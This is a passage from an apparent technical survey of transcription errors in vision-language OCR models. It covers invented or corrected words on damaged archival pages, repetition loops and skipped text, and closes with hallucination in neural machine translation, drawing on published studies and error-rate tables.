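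Lee and colleagues argue that the damage follows the strength of a model's prior, which they infer from the model's type and do not measure. Gemini-3-Flash is the biggest problem for a simple version of this theory. As a general-purpose model, it should have been among the worst, yet in English it was as robust as conventional OCR, and none of its errors on scrambled words restored the original. The Bayesian account can explain this, since sufficiently precise vision outweighs even a strong prior, but Google may also have trained the model to transcribe literally. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a model can have a strong command of language without rewriting what it transcribes. Gemini-3-Flash lost 1.3 to 2.1 points in Korean, however, so its robustness may not extend to every language.

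Researchers have studied people's natural errors less than artificial ones. Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, collected students' handwritten work and kept the students' mistakes in the reference text. They give examples of Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B correcting mistakes that are visible on the page, but do not report a rate. *When Low CER is Not Enough* describes inconsistent correction in archival material, where a VLM corrected the misspelling "avejas" in a Uruguayan document but left "permamentes" unchanged.

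The newest closed models in these experiments are Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, which are smaller and cheaper than their developers' leading models. No experiment covers the leading general-purpose models of late 2026. Those models may share Gemini-3-Flash's robustness, but their high scores on ordinary pages don't show whether they do. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of words on FaithC4's unaltered English pages, but when Lee and colleagues scrambled some of the words, Qwen3.5-4B's WER rose by 2.29 points and Gemini-3-Flash's by 0.13.

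## Guesses at damaged or unclear text

If "prbolem" is clearly printed, the image gives a model evidence against reading it as "problem". A blur, stain or scratch removes much of that evidence, so the language prior has more influence on the reading. If the pixels fit "1975" and "1978" equally well, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the odds between the two years equal the prior odds.

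Choosing the most probable reading of damaged text often gives the right answer. Most readers could restore the missing letters in "the Minis__y of Defence", and so could a language model. Names, dates and amounts are harder to restore because the rest of the sentence seldom determines them. If a model fills such a gap with the most probable candidate, the result will fit the sentence but may well be wrong.

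### Garbled strings and real words

Conventional recognisers also guess, but they draw on expectations about only a few letters at a time, so a bad guess is often not a word. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (Bondarenko and Nikitin, 2026) describes a competition in which programs answered numerical questions about documents. The test documents were low-resolution scans stamped diagonally with "TESTING COPY". Tesseract misread the short codes that labelled each paragraph as strings such as "#72:" and "H&62°". Counting function words, such as "the" and "of", also revealed the damage, since they made up about 22% of Tesseract's output on clean documents but only 9% on the scans.

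A VLM can fail to transcribe a page without leaving any such trace. *CHURRO* (2025), which evaluates models on historical documents, gives the example of a model that could not transcribe an eighteenth-century Dutch letter. Instead of the letter's text, the model wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"), which is grammatical, true and in the right language.

The contrast between VLMs and conventional systems is only a tendency. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that in Ancient Greek editions, the VLMs' wrong words were more often real words than those of the conventional systems. But depending on the VLM, 37% to 57% of errors left the letters intact and changed only an accent or a similar detail.

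Garbled text is also of little use. Bondarenko and Nikitin's program gave both the right answer and the right paragraph for 0.3% of questions when it used Tesseract, and for 13.6% when it used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead. Much of the text was recoverable, since the best team reached 85% on the same scans.

Whether missing or fabricated text is worse depends on what the text is for. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant for exploring civil rights archives. Its developers kept their old OCR transcripts, although one printed page had yielded only two words. They were concerned that a VLM would get the names of people, organisations and places wrong, and they preferred losing information to fabricating it.

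### Microfilm from the Uruguayan dictatorship

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues tested 17 systems on 175 pages from the Berrutti archive, where such names matter a great deal. Historians and human rights investigators use archives of this kind to reconstruct state violence and identify its victims. The Berrutti archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten reports that Uruguayan government agencies produced during the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The researchers chose test pages that represent the collection but leave out sensitive personal information. The scans are black and white, with no greys, and many have heavy noise or overlapping marks.

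Four of the systems were conventional, ten were VLMs specialised for documents, and three were general-purpose VLMs. All ran locally for privacy reasons, which ruled out closed models such as GPT and Gemini. For models that accepted free-form instructions, the prompt was to preserve spelling, dates and numbers, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. The other systems used their built-in prompts.

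| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | general VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | general VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
| Surya-OCR | specialised VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | specialised VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
| docTR | conventional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
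| PP-OCRv5 | conventional | 8.18% | 10.87% | 22.42% | 27.33% |
| Tesseract | conventional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had a median character error rate (CER) less than a third of docTR's, but its mean CER was slightly higher. The median is the CER of the middle page when pages are ranked from best to worst, whereas the mean also reflects how bad the worst pages are. If most of Qwen's pages had a CER of 1.72%, about 17 completely wrong pages out of 175 would raise the mean to 11.17%. A few pages of runaway text could do the same, since CER has no upper limit.

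Difficult pages raised every system's mean error rate, but docTR's mean was only 1.8 times its median, while Qwen's was 6.5 times. Gardella and colleagues conclude that the best VLMs are very accurate on most pages and occasionally fail badly. They do not publish page-by-page results, but the word error rates (WER) also support this conclusion. Scattered wrong letters affect many words, which makes WER much higher than the character error rate (CER), and docTR's mean WER was three times its mean CER. When a whole passage is missing or wrong, the two rates are closer together, and Qwen's mean WER was only 1.4 times its mean CER.

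*Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) found a more extreme gap in a test on the script used for Hindi. On blurred images, DeepSeek-OCR had a median CER of 1.50% but a mean of 73.65%, and it failed catastrophically on about 2% of the samples. A user who checked only a few pages would probably miss these failures.

Gardella and colleagues then compared the transcriptions with the page images and found several recurring kinds of failure. Some transcriptions were incomplete, with large regions of the page missing or the output stuck in a loop. In others, the model corrected the original spelling. Surya corrected spelling less than the other VLMs, but when the image was ambiguous it often wrote English words in Spanish documents, perhaps because its prior for English is stronger.

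The third kind, spurious additions, is the clearest case of guessing. Given a region with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words, despite an instruction to write "[ilegible]", and different models wrote different words. Gardella and colleagues attribute the words to language priors, because models guided by faint traces of the original should have agreed more. When transcribing lists of names, VLMs also added names that were not there, sometimes even when the print was clear. A benchmark in *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) tests whether models mark uncertain regions in damaged documents.

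The fourth kind, semantic substitution, replaces a word with another that changes the meaning. Examples include replacing one person's name with another's and one country with another. The new word usually belonged to the same category as the old one, so the sentence still read naturally.

Most of these substitutions occurred where the text was clearly legible, so damage to the page can't be the whole explanation. A VLM's vision encoder can lose detail, so text that a person can read may still be unclear to the model, but the study did not test this. Its examples show that VLMs invent and exchange names in real archival documents, but it did not count these failures, so it doesn't establish how often they occur or how much more often than with conventional systems.

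### One wrong digit in 2,000 characters

Suppose a typed memo of 2,000 characters, dated June 1975, describes a man as a prisoner. The army has always maintained that it first arrested him in 1976. The memo proves otherwise, but if a transcription gives the date as June 1977, the document appears to support the army's account. The cost in CER is

$$\frac{1}{2000} = 0.05\%.$$

At docTR's median CER of 5.74%, a page of this length would have about 115 character errors. That transcription might look terrible and still have the right year, but its CER would be 115 times that of the transcription with the false date. Changing the prisoner's name from "Carlos" to "Marcos" would add two substitutions, raising the CER by another 0.1 percentage points.

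Averaging the character error rate (CER) over more pages does not reveal errors in key facts. If every page in a collection had one wrong year and no other errors, the collection's CER would still be 0.05%, which most archives would welcome. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking names, dates, identifiers and other key facts in the reference text and scoring them separately.

Conventional OCR is no safer here in principle, since it can misread a digit too.

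Such errors can occur even without character recognition. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel recounts how he and others scanned a construction plan in July 2013 with OCR switched off. In the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85. To save space, the scanner's software cut each page into small image segments, grouped those that looked alike, and stored only one segment from each group. It then used that segment in place of the others, so a 6 could be replaced by a sharp 8.

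Xerox initially told customers that the factory settings prevented the problem. On 11 August, Rick Dastin, a vice president of the company, acknowledged that this was wrong. In *Update on Scanning Issue*, Dastin explained that a software bug allowed substitutions even at the default and highest quality settings. Xerox began releasing patches on 22 August. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. He and his colleagues noticed it only because the room sizes made no sense and the costs were not in ascending order, as they should have been.

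### Eighteenth-century print

Old books are a milder test than damaged microfilm. Most of the text is legible, but the ink has spread, print shows through the paper, and the spelling is unfamiliar. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared TrOCR, a dedicated recogniser, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on such books. Both systems write their output token by token, unlike CTC designs. The researchers trained both on about 195,000 images of single lines, then tested them on about 10,000 lines from other English books. The reference text kept the original spelling.

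Qwen had a character error rate (CER) of 0.60% and TrOCR 1.05%. Qwen also lost less accuracy on poor images. Its CER rose from 0.50% on colour scans to 0.77% on black-and-white ones, while TrOCR's rose from 0.82% to 1.46%. A project might accept either error rate, but some of the two systems' errors were very different.

| Printed text | Output | System |
|---|---|---|
| rigorously enforced | merely enforced | Qwen |
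| Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains | Qwen |
| tarded not the execution | seemed not the execution | Qwen |
| Celtæ | Celteze | TrOCR |
| lords of, see Lords. | jects of, see hards. | TrOCR |
| his inequality to fulfil | his incapable to fulfil | TrOCR |

Most readers would notice that "Celteze" is wrong, but "merely enforced" is good English, so they could miss that it misrepresents the book. The word "tarded" is probably the end of "retarded", split across two lines. Each system received only one line at a time, so the image did not include the start of the word. Some of Qwen's substitutions may therefore come from the test's design, and a model with access to the whole page might avoid them.

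These are selected examples, and the overall counts are less clear-cut. Both systems produced many real-word errors, and the proportions did not clearly separate them, although Vesalainen and colleagues had expected the VLM to tend towards real words when the print was unclear. TrOCR's "incapable" shows that a dedicated recogniser can make this kind of error too, which is unsurprising because it also decodes token by token. About 82% of Qwen's errors and 78% of TrOCR's involved only one or two character edits.

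The models differed more clearly in how far their errors spread. Once TrOCR lost its place in a line, it tended to get a longer stretch wrong, while Qwen's errors usually stayed short. An editor would have less to repair in Qwen's output, but the errors would be harder to find. Vesalainen and colleagues think Qwen's lower error rate may be worth that risk even for scholarly editions, if editors know what to look for.

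### Blank fields and wrong values on receipts

A system that cannot read something could also leave it blank. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, compared how GPT-4o and ARIA handled this choice on 3,000 scans and photographs of Swedish receipts, most of them wrinkled. They considered these the best vision models available for cloud and local use, respectively, when they began, but both are now well behind the state of the art. The test covered five fields: the date, the total, the VAT, the merchant's name and its organisation number, which identifies a Swedish company. Pelgrom and Grahn prompted the models to return an empty value if they could not find the date, name or organisation number.

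| | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes | 644 | 4,858 |
| Field left blank | 73 | 3,579 |
| Wrong value filled in | 571 | about 1,280 |

The last two rows come from adding up the results for each field. Blanks made up 74% of ARIA's mistakes and 11% of GPT-4o's. Pelgrom and Grahn describe ARIA as the more conservative model, which risks omissions, while GPT-4o favours completeness. But ARIA also filled in more than twice as many wrong values as GPT-4o, so its blanks did not make the remaining fields more reliable. It often left the merchant's name or organisation number blank when the information was clearly visible, which suggests it had trouble finding the right item on the receipt as well as reading it.

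Pelgrom and Grahn also sorted the mistakes by probable cause. For GPT-4o, 403 were small errors in otherwise correct answers, such as a misspelling or a 3 in place of an 8. In 138 cases, it failed to identify the information requested. The remaining 103 were values that did not look like misreadings of anything on the receipt, and they attribute these to the training data. Of these values, 94 were organisation numbers. ARIA had 129 such values, and 110 of them were dates.

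These causes are educated guesses, because it is hard to tell from an answer alone where a wrong number came from. If the classification is roughly right, most of GPT-4o's mistakes were ordinary misreadings, and about one in six was made up.

### Photographed clinical reports

VLMs can be safer than conventional OCR even for numbers. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on printed ultrasound reports from pregnancies in India. Clinicians often photograph such reports with their phones, so the images have blur, shadows, rotation and text showing through from the back. The team chose 60 of 340 reports at random and transcribed them by hand. They then measured each system's CER and the share of numbers it reproduced exactly.

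| System | Mean CER | Numbers reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.1% | 95.0% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 94.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 4.0% | 92.7% |
| docTR | 10.8% | 88.4% |
| PaddleOCR | 11.1% | 67.4% |
| Tesseract | 18.9% | 75.6% |

Qwen got about one number in 20 wrong or left it out, compared with about one in nine for docTR and one in three for PaddleOCR. Since a wrong measurement is hard to spot in any transcription, the system with the fewest wrong numbers is the safest of these, even if its other errors are fluent. The VLMs' lead over docTR is less certain than their lead over the other systems. Of the three VLMs, only Qwen differed from docTR by a statistically significant margin.

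One in 20 is still a lot for a medical record, and other errors in a VLM's transcription are little help in identifying pages with wrong numbers. With Tesseract, pages with more character errors also had more wrong numbers, so a garbled page was a reason to check the measurements. For docTR and the three VLMs, Neveditsin and colleagues found no significant relationship after allowing for the length of the report and how many numbers it contained. They take this as a sign that the VLMs preserve numbers even when other text is wrong. It also means that accurate text elsewhere on a page is no particular reason to trust its numbers, although a sample of 60 reports could miss a weak relationship.

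Some of the VLMs' apparent errors were not hallucinations either. When part of another document was visible in the background of a photograph, the VLMs tended to transcribe it. This counted against them because the human transcribers had left that text out.

### When the reference is wrong

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* shows how much a faulty reference text can distort an error rate. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, used Gemini Flash 3.5 to convert a PDF of the 317-page final report of Canada's Mass Casualty Commission. It then compared the result with the text stored inside the PDF, which it assumed to be correct. Despite the title, the comparison covered about 70,000 words, of which about 3.3% differed.

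The consortium checked the differences against the printed pages by hand and found that most came from the stored text, which had errors such as "COvID-19" for "COVID-19" and kept the hyphens of words split across lines. The consortium itemises only about 660 such cases, while 3.3% of 70,000 words is over 2,300, so the breakdown is incomplete. The check left four changes made by Gemini. Three rewrote legible text, and the fourth changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac". In five further runs with an explicit instruction to transcribe character for character, Gemini made zero to two changes per run and got the surname right every time.

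Other systems did worse on the same report. Mistral's OCR service changed Portapique, the community where the killings began, to "Portuguese" several times in each of five runs. Equalify Reflow, which uses Claude to edit a first-pass extraction, changed "Highway 4" to "Highway 2" in one of five runs. ABBYY FineReader, the conventional OCR program in the comparison, made only one error after the testers added French to its language settings. It dropped the stroke from the "ø" in "Utøya".

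The report's pages were clean, so we can infer little from these results about how any of the systems would handle damaged text. The results are still relevant to the error rates in studies of damaged documents. The consortium could settle each disagreement by looking at a clear page, but whoever prepares the reference for a page like those in the Berrutti archive has to work from the same poor image as the model, so some of the "correct" text may be a guess.

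## Skipped passages, repetition and runaway output in transcription

A vision-language model (VLM) can also get whole passages wrong. It may skip a column, repeat one line hundreds of times, or stop after the page number. These failures affect few pages, but they can make a page's transcription useless.

### Length, order and alphabet

A CTC recogniser cannot output more characters than a line has slices, because it labels each of the $T$ slices once and the collapsing step $B$ can only shorten the result:

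$$|B(\pi)| \le T.$$

Double letters slightly reduce the maximum output length, since each pair needs an extra slice for the blank between them. The slices also run in a fixed order along the line, and the recogniser can only output characters from its alphabet. But the output has no minimum length, and if the recogniser labels every slice as blank, it returns nothing.

At each step, the program running a VLM picks one token from a vocabulary that includes characters from many scripts, HTML tags and a marker that ends the output. The output stops only when the program picks that marker or reaches a preset token limit. Nothing in this procedure prevents the model from writing line 12 twice or jumping from line 12 to line 30.

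This openness explains how the character error rate (CER) can far exceed 100%. If the correct text has $N$ characters and the output has $M$, turning one into the other takes at least $M-N$ edits and at most the length of the longer text:

$$\frac{M-N}{N} \;\le\; \text{CER} \;\le\; \frac{\max(M,N)}{N}.$$

A CTC recogniser reading a 60-character line in 240 slices cannot have a CER above 400%, while a VLM's maximum CER depends on its token limit. DeepSeek-OCR had a mean CER of 73.65% on blurred Devanagari text, where 2% of samples failed. If each failed sample had scored 100%, together they would have added only two points to the mean. Assuming the other samples had few errors, the failed ones must have averaged about 3,600%, so their outputs were on average at least 36 times as long as the correct text.

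### How a loop sustains itself

*Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023) describes an early model that converts pages of research papers into formatted text. On 1.5% of test pages, the model repeated a sentence or paragraph until it reached its output limit. These loops usually followed a mistake, in one example a comma written in place of a full stop.

Repetition probably continues because each copy joins the model's input and makes another copy more likely. In ordinary text, a passage that has occurred three times in a row, such as an empty table row, often occurs a fourth time. The image should counteract this, but the model's recent output keeps matching the same place on the page.

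Let $q_k$ be the probability that the model breaks out after the $k$-th copy. The probability that it never does is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-q_k).$$

If the chance of escape $q_k$ stays at 20%, the product falls to zero and the average loop ends after five copies. But if it halves with each copy, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the product levels off at about 0.65, so nearly two thirds of loops would continue until the token limit. These numbers are invented and apply only if the program picks tokens partly at random. Nougat always took the most probable token, so once another copy was the most probable continuation at every step, the loop could not end before the token limit.

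Some loops are inexact repetitions. Blecher and colleagues saw the model alternate between two sentences, change a few words, or count its own repetitions in a list of references.

Some pages are especially likely to cause loops. In the Berrutti archive, *When Low CER is Not Enough* found that loops often began at long rows of dots, where the correct text is repetitive and the model has to stop after the right number of dots. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also mentions blank, degraded and very full pages.

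### Loop rates and remedies

Blecher and colleagues reduced loops by replacing random tokens in the text the decoder received during training, which taught it to continue after a wrong token. This cut failed pages by 32% in documents unlike the training papers. *LOCR* (2024) instead guided the decoder by location on the page. It found loops on 0.5% of research-paper pages, compared with 4.4% for Nougat, which suggests that models loop partly because they lose their place.

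Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, also found that endless repetition was their page-transcription model's most common failure. They reduced it by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of token. With $\ell_i$ as the model's score for token $i$ and $\tau$ as the temperature,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

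If the token that continues a loop scores one point higher than the token that would end it, the odds in favour of the loop are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, at a temperature of 0.1. At 0.8, they are only about 3.5 to 1.

A high temperature also makes wrong letters more likely wherever the model is unsure. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) therefore starts each page at 0.1 and raises the temperature in steps, up to 0.8, only when the model fails to produce an end marker. The first version used 0.8 by default. The change raised olmOCR's score on the team's benchmark from 68.2 to 72.8.

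How often pages need a retry is less clear. The 20% rate in the first report's cost estimates is an assumption. The second report says that retries fell "dramatically" when the model wrote its output in YAML instead of JSON, but gives no figure. Both are structured text formats, but in JSON the model has to close every open quotation mark before it can finish.

More recent models use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. olmOCR 2 earns a reward for producing an end marker, and *LightOnOCR* (2026) has a reward component aimed at repetition. Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026), in *Typhoon OCR 2*, trained two models for Thai, English and Chinese documents with the reward

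$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the output reaches the token limit without an end marker,}\\ m \cdot \max(0.6,\; 1-0.1k) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$m$ measures agreement with the correct output, and $k$ counts the kinds of structural fault, such as heavy repetition or a malformed table. A page scores zero if a loop reaches the limit, even if the text before the loop is almost entirely right. Stopping early to avoid the loop is also penalized, because the missing text lowers $m$.

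The table shows the loop rates in these reports. Several use compressibility to detect loops, because repetitive text compresses much more than ordinary text.

| Model | Pages | Share that loop | Test for a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nougat | research papers | 1.5% | pattern in the token scores |
| Nougat, in the LOCR comparison | research papers | 4.4% | pattern in the token scores |
| LOCR | research papers | 0.5% | pattern in the token scores |
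| LightOnOCR-2-1B, before → after reinforcement learning | olmOCR-Bench | 1.14% → 0.50% | compresses to under 13% of its size |
| Typhoon OCR 2, 2B: base model → fine-tuned → after reinforcement learning | 320 Thai and English pages, mostly photographed | 0.9% → 3.2% → 0.7% | long runs of one line or phrase, or compresses to under 8% |
| Typhoon OCR 2, 0.8B: same stages | same 320 pages | 0.9% → 4.0% → 2.7% | same |

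The models cannot be ranked because the pages and tests differ, as the two figures for Nougat show. A compression test can also flag an accurate transcription of a table with hundreds of identical entries.

Comparisons within a row are more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning more than tripled how often the 2B Typhoon model looped, even as its overall score rose from 67.8 to 77.0. Nonesung and colleagues point out that this training teaches the model to predict the next token of a correct text but never scores pages the model generates itself. Reinforcement learning then fixed looping or other severe failures on about 14 of the 320 pages, which account for 84% of the drop in average text error.

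Some commercial models may loop less. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) gave VLMs 2,465 images of handwriting along with Tesseract's readings to correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped in 3.37% of outputs and Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.42%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models also differed in how they were compressed and run, so the study draws no conclusion about the cause. Even a 0.5% rate would mean looping output for 15,000 pages in an archive of three million.

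### Skipped regions and early endings

A skipped passage may be harder to notice than a loop, which is easy to see. In the Berrutti documents, VLMs left out text at the beginning, middle or end of a page.

Similar lines are one possible cause of skipped and repeated passages. Suppose two clauses of a contract both begin "The tenant shall pay". Once a model has written those words, its recent output matches both places on the page. If its attention moves to the later clause, the model skips everything in between. If its attention moves back to the earlier one, the model transcribes the passage again and may start to loop. CER counts the skipped text as deletions and the repeated text as insertions, so it doesn't identify these jumps.

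Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) write in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that small document models often cut long tables short or lose rows. They give no rate, and their company is promoting a model designed to fix the problem. But token limits alone could cause some of these losses. The long tables they generated for training take 5,000 to 12,000 tokens to write out, so Nougat's limit of 4,096 would cut off every one.

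A model can also produce the end marker too soon. The fine-tuned Typhoon model returned only the page number when given a photographed page of a Thai textbook, but it transcribed the page after reinforcement learning.

A model can also drop text throughout a page. The blog post *Not All VLMs Can Do OCR* describes a test in which a small version of Gemma 4 returned 4,346 characters for a page of about 6,300. The model shortened and garbled sentences, turning "what exactly does this entail?" into "what exactly does suit?". The test was one run on one page, so it can't show how common this is.

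### Added text, other scripts and refusals

Models sometimes add text that isn't on the page. While building olmOCR, Poznanski and colleagues found that VLMs given only a page image tended to complete a sentence that the page left unfinished. Adding text stored in the PDF to the prompt reduced the problem, but many scans have no stored text. They also had to design the output format so that GPT-4o could return no text for a page containing only a photograph, because otherwise it might describe the photograph.

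A software bug had removed every blank page from olmOCR's training data, and the model invented text when it encountered one. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its benchmark score stayed at 78.5, so the benchmark had not detected the problem.

VLMs may also add formatting codes (markup). Karamolegkou and colleagues found that VLMs, unlike Kraken and Tesseract, produced unwanted markup, repetition loops and stray Latin letters in Arabic text. Published error rates can leave out markup because researchers often remove it before scoring, as they did in the Berrutti study.

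Unfamiliar scripts can cause a more complete failure. Nougat, trained almost entirely on English, began looping immediately on non-Latin scripts. Lee and colleagues excluded 29.6% of Gemma4-E2B's Chinese outputs as loops or other complete failures, but only 0.1% of its English outputs. A conventional recogniser also fails on unfamiliar scripts, because it can only output characters from its own alphabet.

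A model or the service running it may also refuse a page. In October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 blocked a high proportion of the olmOCR team's requests because the output too closely resembled its training data. When the team tried Gemini 1.5 Flash again in February 2025, it blocked fewer than 0.3% of requests. The Urdu study recorded five refusals in one part of its tests. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 returned nothing, even after a retry, for one or two of the 2,465 images, depending on which OCR reading it was correcting.

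### Which omissions leave a trace

Conventional OCR also loses passages. If the detector misses a faint heading, the recogniser never receives it, and Li and colleagues note that later stages cannot recover a missed region. The same is true of systems that use a layout detector to select regions for a VLM. The reading order can also be wrong. A program that treats two columns as a single column may alternate between their lines, producing nonsense from correctly read words.

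Recognisers can drop words even when line detection is perfect. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave Kraken the exact outline of every line in their Greek scans. Going by their error counts, Kraken still omitted about 11 of every 1,000 words, the same as Qwen3-VL-8B, while DeepSeek-OCR omitted about 7.

If a conventional system finds a line but cannot read it, it may return an empty box or a low confidence score, with coordinates that show the user where to look. If it never finds the line, it returns no box or score to alert the user to the omission.

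Software can tell when a VLM's output reached the token limit because the end marker is missing. Refusals usually produce a message, an error or an empty result. But a skipped paragraph or an early end marker leaves no such sign. Token probabilities don't help much, because a skipped paragraph has no tokens to score and the rest of the page can have high confidence throughout.

Skipped text is easier to find when a VLM returns coordinates, because reviewers can see which parts of the page its boxes miss. Plain Markdown output has no coordinates, so it doesn't allow this check. While preparing Typhoon's training data, Nonesung and colleagues had larger models draw boxes around the text, then sent a page to human reviewers if the boxes covered too little of its visible text. The reviewers checked 4,562 pages and corrected boxes on 1,961 of them.

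When a page fails repeatedly, the original olmOCR program uses the text stored in the PDF instead. If the page is a scan with no stored text, the result looks the same as a blank page unless the program records the failure.

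## Invented content in translation, from neural systems to large language models

Even before large language models became common in translation, conventional neural machine translation (NMT) networks could produce text that their input did not support, as VLMs can. Researchers studied these hallucinations closely, partly because the worst ones were unrelated to the source.

### Hallucination in NMT

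Some hallucinations appear only after a small change to the source. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) give the example of an English-Chinese network that correctly translated a passage about Republicans Abroad not holding an election. They then deleted a few letters, so that the passage began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election". These misspellings would hardly slow a human translator, but the network produced a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to keep or delete comments.

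Researchers call this hallucination under perturbation. Xu and colleagues looked for it automatically with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Let $y$ be a human translation, $y'$ the network's translation of the clean source, $\tilde x$ the altered source and $\tilde y$ its translation. A case counted if

$$\text{BLEU}(y, y') > 0.3, \qquad \text{BLEU}(y', \tilde y) < 0.03, \qquad \text{BLEU}(\tilde x, \tilde y) < 0.5.$$

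A translation of an altered sentence counted as invented content if it had almost nothing in common with the original translation, the original translation was reasonable, and the network had not simply copied the source. A test starting from 50,000 sentence pairs found 2,200 cases. Misspellings caused 623 of these, capitalising random words caused 270, and inserting one random token at the start of the sentence caused 1,307.

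Other hallucinations occur without such a trigger. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) sorts them into oscillating output, which repeats words or phrases, and detached output, which is fluent but largely or wholly unrelated to the source. The paper's examples come from a German-English network.

| Type | Meaning of the German source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | when the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
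| Strongly detached | bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm | a hotel in the centre of Stockholm is close to the station |
| Fully detached | move into the rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |

They use "hallucination" more narrowly than this report does. They count a wrong name or date as an ordinary error, because it is still a mistranslation of part of the source.

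Hallucinations were hard to find even among outputs flagged as suspicious. The network translated about 1.3 million sentences, and professional translators examined 3,415 of the outputs, selected using various warning signs. Of these, 60% were correct and only 294 were hallucinations (86 oscillating, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached).

Hallucination rates depended heavily on the language. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) ran the M2M-100 networks, which cover 100 languages, on 2,009 Wikipedia sentences in each of 64 directions into or out of English for *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*. They also tested SMaLL100, a small network trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model. The table gives the average share of translations that oscillated or were detached.

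| Network | Little training data | Moderate | Plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.034% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.4% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

A few translation directions with very high hallucination rates raise the figures in the first column. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the median direction with little training data had a rate of 2.2%. The same model translated about 20,000 sentences between English and languages with much more training data, such as German and French, without hallucinating. Hallucinations were more common in translations out of English than into it. The smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated in 6.2% of translations out of English and 1.8% of those into it.

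### Why NMT networks hallucinate

One explanation is bad training data. Developers collect millions of sentence pairs from the web, and some of the translations do not match their sources. According to Xu and colleagues' review of earlier work, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt traced hallucinations on clean text to this kind of noise, and Briakou and Carpuat showed that networks trained on mismatched pairs produce degenerate text more often. The M2M-100 study found particularly direct evidence in Tamil, where more than one in eight hallucinations contained toxic language and different models produced the same toxic sentences for unrelated sources. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for these sentences in the web data used to build the training set.

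A related explanation is that the network memorises particular training examples and reproduces them when something in the source triggers them. Raunak and colleagues linked hallucination under perturbation to memorised examples of unusual sentences. But exact copying does not explain much of the German-English data. The 118 fully detached outputs contained only 44 different sentences, so the network was reusing material, but *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* reports that just 4 of the 44 were exact copies of a training translation. The others contained long stretches that were common in the training data, so the network seems to have combined familiar pieces of text.

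Two further results fit this account. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had the network retranslate suspicious sentences with random parts of the network switched off, and correct translations replaced most of the hallucinations. The network could translate these sentences but had gone wrong on one attempt. Fully detached outputs were the hardest to correct. Similarly, one M2M-100 model could often repair another's oscillating translation but was less successful with detached ones. All the M2M-100 models learned from the same data, so a fault in the data would affect them all.

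Neither explanation describes what happens inside the network during a hallucination. Xu and colleagues measured the source's share of influence in hallucinations that the network had produced by itself, and found that it was slightly higher in hallucinations, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment by Voita and colleagues with false starts, which used the same kind of measurement, had suggested instead that the network stops using the source when it hallucinates.

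What did differ was how the source's share was distributed. In a normal translation, the influence moves from one source word to another as the output progresses. In a hallucination, it came from a few tokens, mostly near the start of the sentence, and stayed there. Xu and colleagues measured this with a staticity score. In its simplest form, for an output of $T$ tokens, it compares the list of source contributions $R_t$ at each step $t$ with the list at the next step:

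$$s = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos(R_t, R_{t+1}).$$

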